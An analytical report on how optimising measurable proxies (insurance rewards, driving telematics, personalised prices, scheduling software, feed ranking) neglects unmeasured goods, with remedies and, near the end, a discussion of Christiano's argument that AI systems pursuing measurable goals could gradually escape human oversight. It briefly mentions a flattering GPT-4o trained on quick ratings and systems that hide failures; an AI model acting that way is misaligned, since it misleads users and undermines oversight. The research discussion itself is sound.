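A life insurer has a better reason than most companies to want its customers to be healthy, because it earns more if they live longer. Vitality, a programme created by the South African insurer Discovery, builds on this by giving members points for steps, workouts and health checks, which they can exchange for rewards and discounts. In one offer, a member gets an Apple Watch for a small initial payment and then pays more in any month when she doesn't exercise enough.

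Hafner, Pollard and Van Stolk (2018), in *Incentives and physical activity*, studied more than 400,000 members in Britain, the United States and South Africa. Members who took up the watch offer recorded 34% more active days than those with rewards alone, or almost five more a month. But Vitality commissioned the study, and the watches were not assigned at random, so people who were about to become more active may have been keener to get one.

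Similar payments have had smaller and shorter-lived effects in randomised trials. Patel, Asch and colleagues (2016) gave 281 overweight adults a goal of 7,000 steps a day. Some started each month with $42 and lost $1.40 for every day they missed, which resembles the watch offer. They reached the goal on 45% of days, compared with 30% for people who got no money. The payments stopped after thirteen weeks, and the groups did not clearly differ over the next thirteen. Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues (2016) studied 800 employees in Singapore. Cash made people more active for six months, but the gain faded after the cash ended, and their health did not measurably improve.

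None of this research measured what such schemes do to autonomy. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) provides the nearest evidence. In its experiments, people who tracked an enjoyable activity, such as walking, did more of it but enjoyed it less. Tracking made it feel like work. Etkin's participants had no insurer and no money at stake, so the result applies to Vitality only if payment reduces enjoyment at least as much as tracking does. Still, it suggests how a walk could become both healthier and less restful.

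Car insurers use phones or plug-in devices to record how customers drive, a practice called *telematics*. They set discounts and surcharges by measures such as hard braking, mileage and night driving. There is good evidence of a benefit. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial among 1,653 customers of Progressive's Snapshot scheme who often handled their phones while driving. Weekly goals and competition with other drivers cut handheld use by about a fifth, or by more than a quarter when combined with prize money. Both effects lasted until monitoring ended, one to two months after the programme stopped.

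The other measures are less clearly in the driver's interest. Driving at one in the morning is riskier than driving at noon, so it makes sense for an insurer to charge more for it. But a supermarket worker whose shift ends at midnight can't choose a safer hour to go home, and she may pay a higher premium because of a shift that her employer's scheduling software helped set.

### From the supermarket till to the insurer

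Discovery also runs one of the best-documented data flows between a shop and an insurer. When a member of its HealthyFood programme identifies herself at the till of Pick n Pay, a South African supermarket chain, the scanner records which of her purchases are on Discovery's list of healthy foods. Discovery then refunds 10% of their price, or 25% if she has also filled in a health questionnaire, up to a monthly limit.

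Sturm, An and colleagues (2013) analysed the scanner data of about 170,000 households. The 10% refund was associated with a 6.0% rise in healthy food's share of grocery spending, and the 25% refund with a 9.3% rise. Households chose whether to join, so some may have been changing their diets anyway. In a companion survey, members reported eating more fruit and less fast food, but An, Patel and colleagues (2013) found no strong evidence that they were less likely to be obese.

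As with Margaret's crackers, a company with its own interests nudges Discovery members towards less salt, but a member knows about the arrangement, gets money for it and still chooses her own groceries. She probably has more control than Margaret, though the studies measured food and body weight, not how much freedom people felt they had.

A second flow of data reached insurers without some drivers' knowledge. General Motors used a feature called Smart Driver to record how customers drove, and sold the data to brokers who supplied insurers. In March 2024 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described a driver whose premium had risen by 21%. When he asked the broker LexisNexis for his file, he received a record of 640 trips, with the times of hard braking and fast acceleration. General Motors stopped the sales that month. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, alleged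 that the company had misled customers into signing up. In January 2025 it announced a settlement that bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

Insurers weigh many factors together, so it is hard to say how many premiums rose because of Smart Driver. The law also prevents such increases in some kinds of insurance. A Medicare Advantage plan must charge all its members in an area the same premium, so if Margaret had that kind of cover, her insurer could not have raised hers because of one bad night.

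### Prices that differ between shoppers

Shops have long varied prices by place and season, and software now lets them vary prices between people. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published the results of a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time on Instacart, an American delivery service. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. The differences came from experiments run with Eversight, Instacart's pricing software, which retailers use to find more profitable prices. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not base them on personal data. It stopped the experiments later that month.

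Fully personalised prices can help more people than they hurt. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter and then tested individual prices in the field. Personalisation raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Over 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would lose, because those paying more would lose more than the others would gain. The customers were businesses, which may shop around more carefully than individual consumers.

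These studies measure money but leave out a shopper's ability to know the normal price of a tin of tomatoes, and so part of her ability to choose well without help. There appears to be no study of how years of software-chosen prices and substitutions affect that ability, or Margaret's pride in choosing.

### Software that decides when people work

Retail software also affects shop workers, and the evidence on this is much better. Chains use products such as Kronos to forecast customer numbers and match staffing to them as closely as possible. The software acts for the employer, and its target combines sales and labour cost but doesn't include what an employee might do with her day off.

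In *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014), Jodi Kantor of the *New York Times* followed a Starbucks barista who rarely knew her hours more than three days before the week began. One Friday she was scheduled to work until 11 at night and start again at 4 the next morning. A worker like her may have plenty of hours off, but she can't easily rest on an afternoon when a manager might call her in.

Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest American retail and food companies. Those with unstable schedules slept worse and were more distressed and less happy, and instability was more closely tied to these outcomes than low pay was. The study is a survey, so part of the link may arise because people with troubled lives end up in the jobs with the least stable schedules.

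A Seattle law provided a stronger test. Since July 2017, it has required large retail and food companies to give two weeks' notice of shifts and to pay employees extra for late changes and for working two shifts less than ten hours apart. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) compared changes among Seattle's workers with changes among similar workers in other cities. Schedules became more predictable, and the share of workers who reported good sleep rose by roughly ten percentage points relative to the other cities. Something else in Seattle could have caused these improvements, but it would have had to affect mainly the workers the law covered. The study is some of the best evidence that changing what a company may do with people's time improves their rest, in this case through work schedules rather than screens.

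Steadier shifts need not cost the employer money. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 28 Gap clothing stores into 19 that adopted steadier schedules and 9 that did not. The changes included more consistent start times, an app for swapping shifts and a minimum of about 20 hours a week for some staff. Median sales rose by 7%. A later journal article by the same team gives a more cautious 3.3% increase in sales and a 1.8% reduction in labour. Workers' sleep quality also improved modestly.

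So Gap had been losing money through the way it scheduled its staff. A manager who cuts two hours from a quiet Tuesday sees the saving at once, but no report shows the sale that an experienced assistant would have made in that time. In this case, letting staff rest also helped the company meet its target, though its usual measures didn't show this.

The same study traced much of the instability to headquarters, which changed delivery dates and promotions at short notice, so software is not the only cause. Managers also drew up bad schedules by hand long before Kronos. People still decide whether to reshuffle shifts every few days, though software makes it easy.

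### Who defends what the target omits

These domains differ in whether anyone has the job, or at least a motive, to defend the omitted good.

| Omitted good | Who defends it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Help for Black patients who are equally ill | Researchers and state regulators | The manufacturer tested a better target |
| Time to recover after hospital | Doctors, care providers, senators, an inspector general, the courts | Successful appeals and forced disclosure |
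| Sleep and usable time off | Unions, worker groups and city councils | Notice laws in Seattle and elsewhere |
| Control over one's driving data | A federal regulator and the press | A five-year ban for one company |
| Knowing what a fair price is | Consumer groups and some states | Instacart stopped its tests |
| An older person's say over her own home | Care staff and relatives, who may want the monitoring themselves | Little |
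| Enjoying an unrecorded walk or choosing one's own groceries | Nobody in particular | None |

Patients leaving hospital have the most defenders. Two government reports appeared in 2026, and the American Medical Association used them to press its long-standing complaint about delayed care in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. Senators from both parties wrote to the three big insurers, as described in *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. This attention has produced a lot of information, but it is less clear that it has produced more care, since insurers were still refusing one in eight nursing-facility requests in June 2024.

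Seattle's workers have fewer powerful allies but a more tangible result. Their campaign turned a vague complaint about having no life outside work into two rules, fourteen days' notice of schedules and ten hours' rest between shifts, which an inspector can check without knowing how anyone feels.

Defenders also have interests. In LeadingAge's *Post-Acute Care Organizations Commend Release of Senate Investigation into Medicare Advantage Denials* (2024), groups representing about 35,000 care providers welcomed the Senate report. Many of their members earn money when patients stay longer, so they would probably object to a justified refusal too. That doesn't make them wrong, and their income helps pay for the staff who write statements and lobby senators. Nobody earns money from the hour James spends on his stoop, so no trade association has a reason to count how many such hours are left.

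## Ways to protect goods that have no metric

Protecting James's hour on the stoop means changing what companies aim for, how hard they pursue it, how much of his time they may take, or who acts for him. These remedies differ in what somebody has to measure, who has to act, and whether they still work if his other systems don't change. The last test is the hardest to pass, because most remedies change one system at a time.

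### Adding other signals to the target

A *non-engagement signal* is information about what users value that doesn't come from their use of the product. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a one-day workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms. They see most promise in two kinds of signal. A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example as spam or as informative. An item survey asks a user about one post, for example whether it was worth her time. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said.

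The prediction then becomes another term in the ranking formula. With Twitter's 2023 weights, the insult in the earlier example scored 1.13 and the friend's holiday photo 0.39. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling the photo worth her time and a 20% chance of saying the same about the insult. A weight of 2 on that answer puts the photo just ahead, at 1.59 to 1.53.

Such predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the top tenth of posts by predicted answer would still score 0.35 standard deviations above average on actual answers, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

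Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video on about 0.5% of views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains a separate part of its model on these answers so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them. Li, He and colleagues report that satisfaction rose in live tests and that the business gained too. Nearly all of them work for Kuaishou, though, and they validated the question by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual, which is a poor check on the cases that matter most, where satisfaction and engagement diverge. The question also appears while the video is still playing, so it can't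 record what viewers think of their whole evening.

### What it costs in use

Giving up engagement ranking is expensive. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, their time on the two platforms fell by 20% and 10% over three months. Adding quality terms costs far less, and the cost may not last:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
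| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

These are companies' own accounts of a few tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar workshop with experts from 15 platforms. The experts thought that published work exaggerates how often an effect changes direction, because reversals are more interesting to read about. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions.

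Most companies run their tests for two weeks or less. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test picks up only 28% of the total. A company could reject a better feed because it stopped the test too early.

The largest independent test found small effects in both directions. Stray and colleagues used five alternative rankings to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, but only on desktop computers. On average, the rankings reduced dislike of political opponents by about 0.03 SD. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. Similarly, according to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms' ranking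 changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Narrow aims, such as sparing teenagers unwanted messages from strangers, are easier to achieve.

### What added signals still miss

Adding a term to the ranking formula doesn't change the company's goals. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the formula from the measures that decide whether a change launches, and both from the company's overall goals, such as daily users and revenue. A signal that reduces use for three weeks and then makes up the loss can be acceptable at all three levels. But the company would probably not keep a feed that got people to bed half an hour earlier and permanently lost that half hour of use, however pleased they were.

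Survey answers also depend on the wording. Participants at the workshop said that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. A platform can try out wordings until an innocuous question gets answers that justify a change it already wanted to make. Someone must also decide how much weight to give the answers. In the four-attribute feed, a rough weight was much better than none, but surveys about posts can't supply even a rough weight for rest, because nobody is asked about the hour they didn't spend on the app.

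Users could instead adjust the feed themselves, which requires no prediction. On most platforms, though, only a few per cent adjust it beyond choosing whom to follow. Whoever sets the default largely determines how many people use a setting. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% turned the setting on, but 35% kept it when it was on by default.

One company could make all of these changes on its own, but they would not affect Margaret's other four systems. If its feed becomes gentler, she may spend her evening on a less gentle one instead.

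### Holding the omitted goods fixed

A company could restrain the system instead of improving its target. In one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the system may raise its target only in ways that leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the target is then a gain for the person, if the target values the remaining attributes as she does. The four-attribute feed that began at (3, 3, 6, 6) would stop at about (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), and its overall value would rise from 18 to 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1. The feed that began at (3, 3, 3, 3) would reach an overall value of 18.8.

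Neth objects that people can hardly keep steady what they can't measure, and this is true of Margaret's pride in choosing her food. But a company can sometimes keep its own behaviour steady instead. It can send no more notifications than last year, or leave her shopping list alone unless she asks, without knowing anything about her calm or her pride. This restraint is crude because it also blocks changes she would welcome, and it covers only the ways of causing harm that somebody has thought of.

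When several systems affect the same good, it is also unclear what keeping it "fixed" means. Suppose a feed must leave Margaret's two hours of daily rest unchanged, and then a new game takes up one of them. If the baseline is her rest on the day she installed the feed, the feed has to restore the hour that the game took. If the baseline is the rest she would have without the feed, the feed can comply even though her rest has halved. The second rule is fairer to the feed's company, but it can completely fail to protect her rest. If any one of five apps would fill her evening by itself, removing one would give her no more rest, so all five companies can truthfully report that their app has no effect.

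### Changing the target, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting a person replace the target at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only when this is necessary to raise a targeted one, and that it acts slowly relative to how often the person checks it.

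The person then needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*,

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

which is how much overall value *U* changes per unit of budget *C* spent on attribute *i*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that targeting the most sensitive attributes makes her better off, as long as the state stays close enough to where it started. In the four-attribute feed the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the scarcest attributes matter most. At (3, 3, 6, 6), it is 1/6 for revenue and quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being. The designers' original target is thus the right one to begin with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and optimisation should stop. From (6, 6, 3, 3), the right target would be diversity and well-being.

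They also combine the two remedies. If the person always targets the most and least sensitive attributes while the system holds the others fixed, she eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that anyone who could measure all this would have little reason to use a partial target.

Neth's own, more modest suggestion is that people pursue the best target they can find, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much. On the route from (3, 3, 6, 6) described earlier, a user who noticed the turning point would stop the feed at its peak value of 20. Neth concedes that things may get worse from the first step, and that harm may show up late or have another cause.

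The last difficulty grows with the number of systems. Suppose each of five apps takes ten minutes of Margaret's rest. She deletes one, and the others take up three quarters of the freed time, as happened when people left Facebook. She gets back two and a half minutes, doesn't notice the difference and concludes that the app was harmless. She would learn more by stopping all five for a fortnight and then bringing them back one at a time. She can do this with apps, but only her insurer can switch off the model it uses.

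### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a limit on optimisation that doesn't require anyone to notice the harm. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the line-ups of posts that human editors might choose. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution, whereas a maximiser takes the option with the highest score.

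No option can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. The expected amount of any harm, even one nobody has thought of, is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it was. Suppose the editors' line-ups keep a user awake until two in the morning on one night in 1,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will do so on at most one night in 100. A maximiser might do so every night if those line-ups score best.

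This is good protection against rare disasters, but losses of rest are mostly small and common. If a user already loses an average of ten minutes of rest a night with the editors' line-ups, the same quantilizer guarantees only that her average loss will be no more than 100 minutes. The starting distribution also has to be reasonably safe, and a company's recent behaviour may not be if it is already the result of years of optimisation.

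The guarantee weakens quickly when several systems use the method independently. Choosing from the top tenth can make each choice ten times as likely, so a particular combination of choices by five systems can become 100,000 times as likely. A harmful coincidence that would occur on one evening in a million could occur on one in ten. A company using the method would also have to accept a lower score while its rivals kept maximising, so it is hard to see why any company would adopt it voluntarily.

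### Caps on use

Limits on the shared resource, users' time, avoid most of these measurement problems because phones already count minutes. Ichihashi and Kim find that limiting platform use can also make the platforms less addictive.

In their example of two rival services and a user with a time limit of 1.2, each service chose an addictiveness of 0.21 to avoid losing time to the other. The user spent 0.6 on each, for a payoff of 0.05. If a rule caps each service at 0.6, then by the same formulas neither can win more time by becoming more addictive, so both choose zero. Her payoff rises to 0.30 because the services are no longer addictive, even though she spends as long on each as before.

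However, a cap on each service does little for rest. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the limit. The industry group NetChoice challenged it in court. Even if every company complies, a child with six apps can still spend six hours a day on them. A cap on total phone use would stop children from switching to another app when they reach the limit, but it would count a call to a grandmother the same as scrolling. Adults can set their own limits, and in the *Digital Addiction* experiment these cut use by 22 minutes a day without any company's help.

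### A tax on attention

A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges a company for the harm its business does to others. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose one on capturing attention. Ideally, the rate would equal the difference between what an extra unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform to obtain. They accept that this is hard to measure, and extend a simpler formula by Carnovale and Ramirez. For each user, the platform would owe

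*f*(*x* − *x*₀) + *g*(*n* − *n*₀)

where *x* is the time she spends on it, *n* is the number of notifications it sends her, and *x*₀ and *n*₀ are thresholds below which it pays nothing. The functions *f* and *g* set how fast the charge rises. Carnovale and Ramirez would tie the charge on time to the revenue that the extra time brings in.

A platform might respond by holding back notifications as a user approaches the threshold. But the formula applies to one platform at a time. With thresholds of 60 minutes and ten notifications a day, ten apps that each take 50 minutes and send nine notifications owe nothing, even though together they take more than eight hours of the user's day and interrupt her 90 times.

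The effect of the tax depends on how many owners it covers as well as on its rate. In the 16-hour example with ten systems, the person had 1.8 hours of rest. A tax that halves what her time is worth to all ten owners raises her rest to 3.5 hours. If the tax falls on only one owner, that owner stops competing, the other nine take almost all the freed time, and she gains about a minute of rest. This is a reason to be cautious about taxing only the very large platforms, an option that Belgroun and colleagues discuss because small companies would find compliance harder.

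The comparison with pollution is also imperfect, because much of the harm they list, such as poor sleep and loss of control, falls on users rather than third parties. Self-control problems could still justify a tax, as could the collective trap that the TikTok study found, in which each student's presence makes it harder for others to leave. But many of the health studies they cite are correlational, and randomised trials of leaving social media found small average effects. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the size of a risk is certain. The principle may justify a low tax, but it gives no way to set the rate.

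Taxing bad content instead of time would bring back the original measurement problem. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) simulates a network where users bid for places in one another's feeds and those who post low-quality material have less to bid with. The scheme assumes that software for scoring quality already exists.

### Legal floors

A floor reserves a minimum for the person and lets companies compete for what remains. Examples include Seattle's law requiring advance notice of work schedules and Europe's rule requiring eleven hours off between working days. Compliance with both is easy to check, and workers in Seattle slept better after the notice law.

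Floors work no matter how many systems compete for the person's time. Suppose ten systems may compete for only 12 of her 16 hours, and each hour is worth as much to them as before. By the earlier formulas, she keeps about 1.7 of those 12 hours, plus the four protected ones. Her rest rises from 1.8 hours to about 5.7, a gain of almost the full four hours that the floor protects.

A protected period of rest is difficult to enforce outside work. An employer knows when a shift ends, and usually no other employer has a claim on the same evening. Nobody has comparable authority over a person's phone, and most adults would object if the state claimed it. A more limited approach is to regulate contact that companies initiate. Since 2024, Australian employees have generally been able to ignore contact from their employer outside working hours. New York and California have passed laws against sending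 minors notifications from addictive feeds at night without a parent's consent. Such rules protect people's chance to rest but let them decide how to use it.

### An agent of one's own

None of Margaret's five systems acts on her behalf. An AI agent of her own might do so, and it could see across all five. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, considers assistants that run on the user's side, query several shops at once and compare the results using the user's history with all of them. Such an agent can act even if the shops change nothing, though Sun expects some sellers to tailor their product data to fool it.

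The agent still works from a proxy for what the user wants. If she wants a light laptop with a long battery life, it may search for anything under 1.2 kilograms with 16 hours of battery. If she asks only for a reliable laptop, it may buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore tastes she never mentioned. Sun recommends that agents ask more questions before they act.

Sun argues that delegation suits purchases, whose value lies in the outcome, but not reading or watching, which people have to do for themselves. The distinction is useful, but Margaret's groceries don't fit it. Part of what she lost was choosing them herself, and even a loyal agent that filled her basket perfectly would take that away. To keep choosing, she would have to tell the agent to block substitutions and otherwise leave the list to her.

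An AI agent's loyalty depends partly on who pays for it. Schrage argues that without a written charter, an agent inherits whatever objective its platform optimises. The charter would set out what the agent may do and when it must check with its user. In his example, a finance chief tells her agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more, then orders it at 11 p.m. to approve one. The agent records the conflict for her to settle, without obeying or refusing the order. The same mechanism could work for someone who decides at breakfast to stop watching videos at ten that night. Schrage reports no trial of it, and the record would have no effect if the user never read it.

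How an assistant is trained matters as much as how it is paid for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares signals for training Meta's assistant, Meta AI, by how strongly each is associated with new users remaining active in their second week. "Love" reactions had a stronger association than thumbs-up reactions. An assistant trained on the signal that best predicts return visits may be pleasant and useful, but it seems poorly suited to protecting someone's evening from other products designed to bring users back.

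The law could instead impose a *fiduciary duty*, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Jack Balkin, 2016) argues that companies that hold people's data should owe them a similar duty. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) replies that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose income may depend on the very practices that harm users. This objection is much weaker against an agent that users pay for and can replace. Somebody would also have to decide what Margaret's interests are, though a court could at least forbid her agent to take commission from the grocer.

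### The law on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, if necessary by changing how the services are designed. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the Act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms it, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

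The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to cover addictive design and other practices. In its work programme, it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are unlikely to apply for some years.

American states have concentrated on children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds based on a minor's personal data unless a parent agrees. Neither law requires proof that a particular feed harmed anyone, so they are easier to enforce but also cover harmless feeds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand.

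Juries have done more than legislatures to protect individual users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Both companies disputed the verdict. The case was the first of thousands of similar claims to go to trial, so its effect on product design may depend on later verdicts and appeals.

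### Testing several systems together

None of these laws requires anyone to test the combined effect of several companies' products. A platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act covers its own service. The Los Angeles jury came closest to considering a joint effect, because it had to divide responsibility for one person's harm. It assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube. But it was judging a single case after the harm had occurred, without a comparison group.

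A proper test would measure how much time and attention people have left, not only how much each product takes. Useful measures include waking time with no product in use, the longest stretch without an interruption, notifications from all sources, and scores on a standard attention test. Researchers would also have to ask people how free their choices felt, because no log records that. They would need to test the products both separately and together.

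Regulators would then need a way to share out responsibility. In the earlier example, a feed alone reduced rest by 20 minutes, a health app alone reduced it by 10, and the two together reduced it by 50. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method averages what each product adds to the loss when it comes first and when it comes second. The feed adds 20 minutes when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its share is 30. The health app adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. This is a convention for dividing a total, and a court might prefer to blame the company that knew about the interaction.

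The data are also hard to obtain, because rival companies have little reason to pool theirs and a shared record of how everyone spends their evenings would be a serious privacy risk. Recruiting volunteers can avoid both problems, as in Stray and colleagues' browser-extension trial. That trial varied the ranking but not the number of feeds it covered, so the results can't show whether the effects of the three feeds add up. A repeat that changed one feed for some participants and all three for others could begin to answer that question.

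## The argument that the loss would be large and lasting

Most of these remedies depend on people noticing a loss and being able to act on it. Some AI risk researchers think people could become unable to do either. Their argument is about whole societies and about systems far more capable than a grocery service, so the evidence on today's feeds and insurers bears on it only indirectly.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave the best-known version. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes two ways things could go wrong. One is a sudden breakdown caused by AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The other, which he covers in Part I of the essay, is slower. People gradually lose the ability to steer society because machines are so good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asks whether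 that decline could become permanent. Neither writer numbers the premises, but together their argument comes to this:

1. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue, and helps less with goals that are hard to measure.
2. Systems with easily measured goals therefore come to steer much of society.
3. The goods that these goals leave out matter a great deal, and nothing secures a minimum of them.
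4. People fail to correct the course, because the systems grow too complex to oversee and their combined optimisation works against change.

If all four hold, people lose much of what they value and never get it back.

### What trial and error can reach

In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result separates good help from bad. Machine learning widens the gap in difficulty between the two tasks by trying an enormous number of strategies. For the same reason, it can raise people's reported life satisfaction more easily than it can help them live well.

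In this premise, an "easily measured" goal is one that a system can measure with little effort, often, and soon after it acts. GDP doesn't qualify, because countries have published only a few hundred figures, far too few for trial and error. A grocery service records millions of baskets, each soon after the suggestion that shaped it. The premise is therefore narrower than it first sounds, but it still covers clicks, sales and minutes of use.

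In the comments on the essay, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already pursue what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to be biased towards measurable goals. He was describing the machine learning he knew, which largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, and he thought that overcoming the bias would in some sense require solving alignment.

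Chatbots have since strengthened Baumann's case. A user can now ask one to help with the shopping but leave the enjoyable choices to her, and it can interpret this roughly as she intends, even though nobody has measured which choices are enjoyable. The difficulty now is checking whether it did what she wanted. Developers still train these models partly on quick ratings, which produced the flattering version of GPT-4o.

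A company can also check a finished product much more thoroughly than it can check each training example, for instance by following users for six months before a full launch. But if it then adjusts the product until the six-month results look good, the study becomes another target. So the first premise describes a real tendency, and how strong it remains depends on how well models learn to follow the intent behind a request.

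### How the systems would come to steer

Christiano imagines a police force that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security. At first this does some good, but eventually the force gets better numbers by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. He expects similar changes in companies, investment and legislation.

Competition would lead organisations to hand over this much control. Clarke points out that a company or government that refuses to use AI for its short-term objectives will lose customers or votes to one that does. His example is a police department that keeps using a biased prediction tool because dropping it would raise reported crime and damage its chief's career. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it isn't obvious people would reject the tool on reflection if the alternative were more crime, higher costs and officers with biases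 of their own.

People have sometimes overruled their algorithms. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet with the simplex algorithm, his method for finding the best option under a set of constraints. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he relied on common sense instead. Perhaps societies usually try a new method on everything, notice the absurd results and keep the useful ones.

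But Dantzig saw his diet before he ate it, whereas Margaret's grocery service had already changed her order. And a swap that hurts her pride a little doesn't look absurd to anyone.

Many institutions also resist optimisation. Governments ignore much of the advice they get on how to raise GDP, and the largest technology companies have enough cash to survive a bad year. Much of what makes a company succeed, such as inventing something, is hard to measure. The pressure to hand everything to a system that maximises this quarter's numbers may therefore be weaker than proponents of the argument assume, at least outside businesses whose revenue depends on clicks.

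Useful technology also tends to give people more control over their lives. Search companies optimise for clicks and revenue, yet search engines have made it far easier to find things out. If AI does the same on a larger scale, people may become better at steering society. Christiano can accept much of this, and he expects people to get richer for a while. But he worries that human reasoning, which is now almost the only thing that deliberately steers society, will have less relative influence as other kinds of reasoning improve.

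Relative influence is different from rest or attention, though. A child has little say in how a household runs, but she may have every afternoon free, depending on what her parents care about. She does lack independence, which, of the goods in this report's main cases, is the one most directly at risk if Christiano's second premise is true.

Clarke assumes a world where AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, so the fact that no large, lasting loss has happened yet is not a strong objection. For the same reason, a harmful feed today is only weak evidence that such a loss will happen.

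### How much people would lose

The formal results on partial targets support the third premise only for goods that compete with the target, and only down to a floor. Some goods, such as sleep, have a floor for biological reasons. Most companies lose something if sleep collapses, because people who barely sleep can't work, shop or pay premiums, but no similar limit protects people's ability to choose their own crackers.

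Clarke thinks it is an open question how bad the resulting world would be, and lists four possibilities:

- People become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out.
- They live without disease or ageing, but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds and have no real freedom.
- They live better than people do now, but their values have only a small influence on the future.
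- They live much better than now, because they corrected the proxies along the way and captured most of what matters.

He takes Christiano to mean the third. In that world the loss is mostly missed potential, and a person like Margaret might be perfectly content. Readers who care mainly about the very long run will still consider it a disaster, while others may consider it a success with a regrettable limit.

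Clarke also compares two existing systems built around measurable goals. CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge officers, at first seemed to make cities safer. It then encouraged officers to leave crimes unrecorded and to target people who resembled known offenders. Clarke, relying on a podcast, says that reported crime in New York was down 80% when officers put the real fall at about 40%. His other case is the pressure on academics to publish. It does some harm, but important research continues, and no clearly better system is available. Both systems use partial targets, yet Clarke thinks CompStat may have done more harm than good, while the pressure to publish may have been beneficial on balance. Knowing that a target is partial is therefore not enough to tell how large the loss will be.

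### Five obstacles to correction

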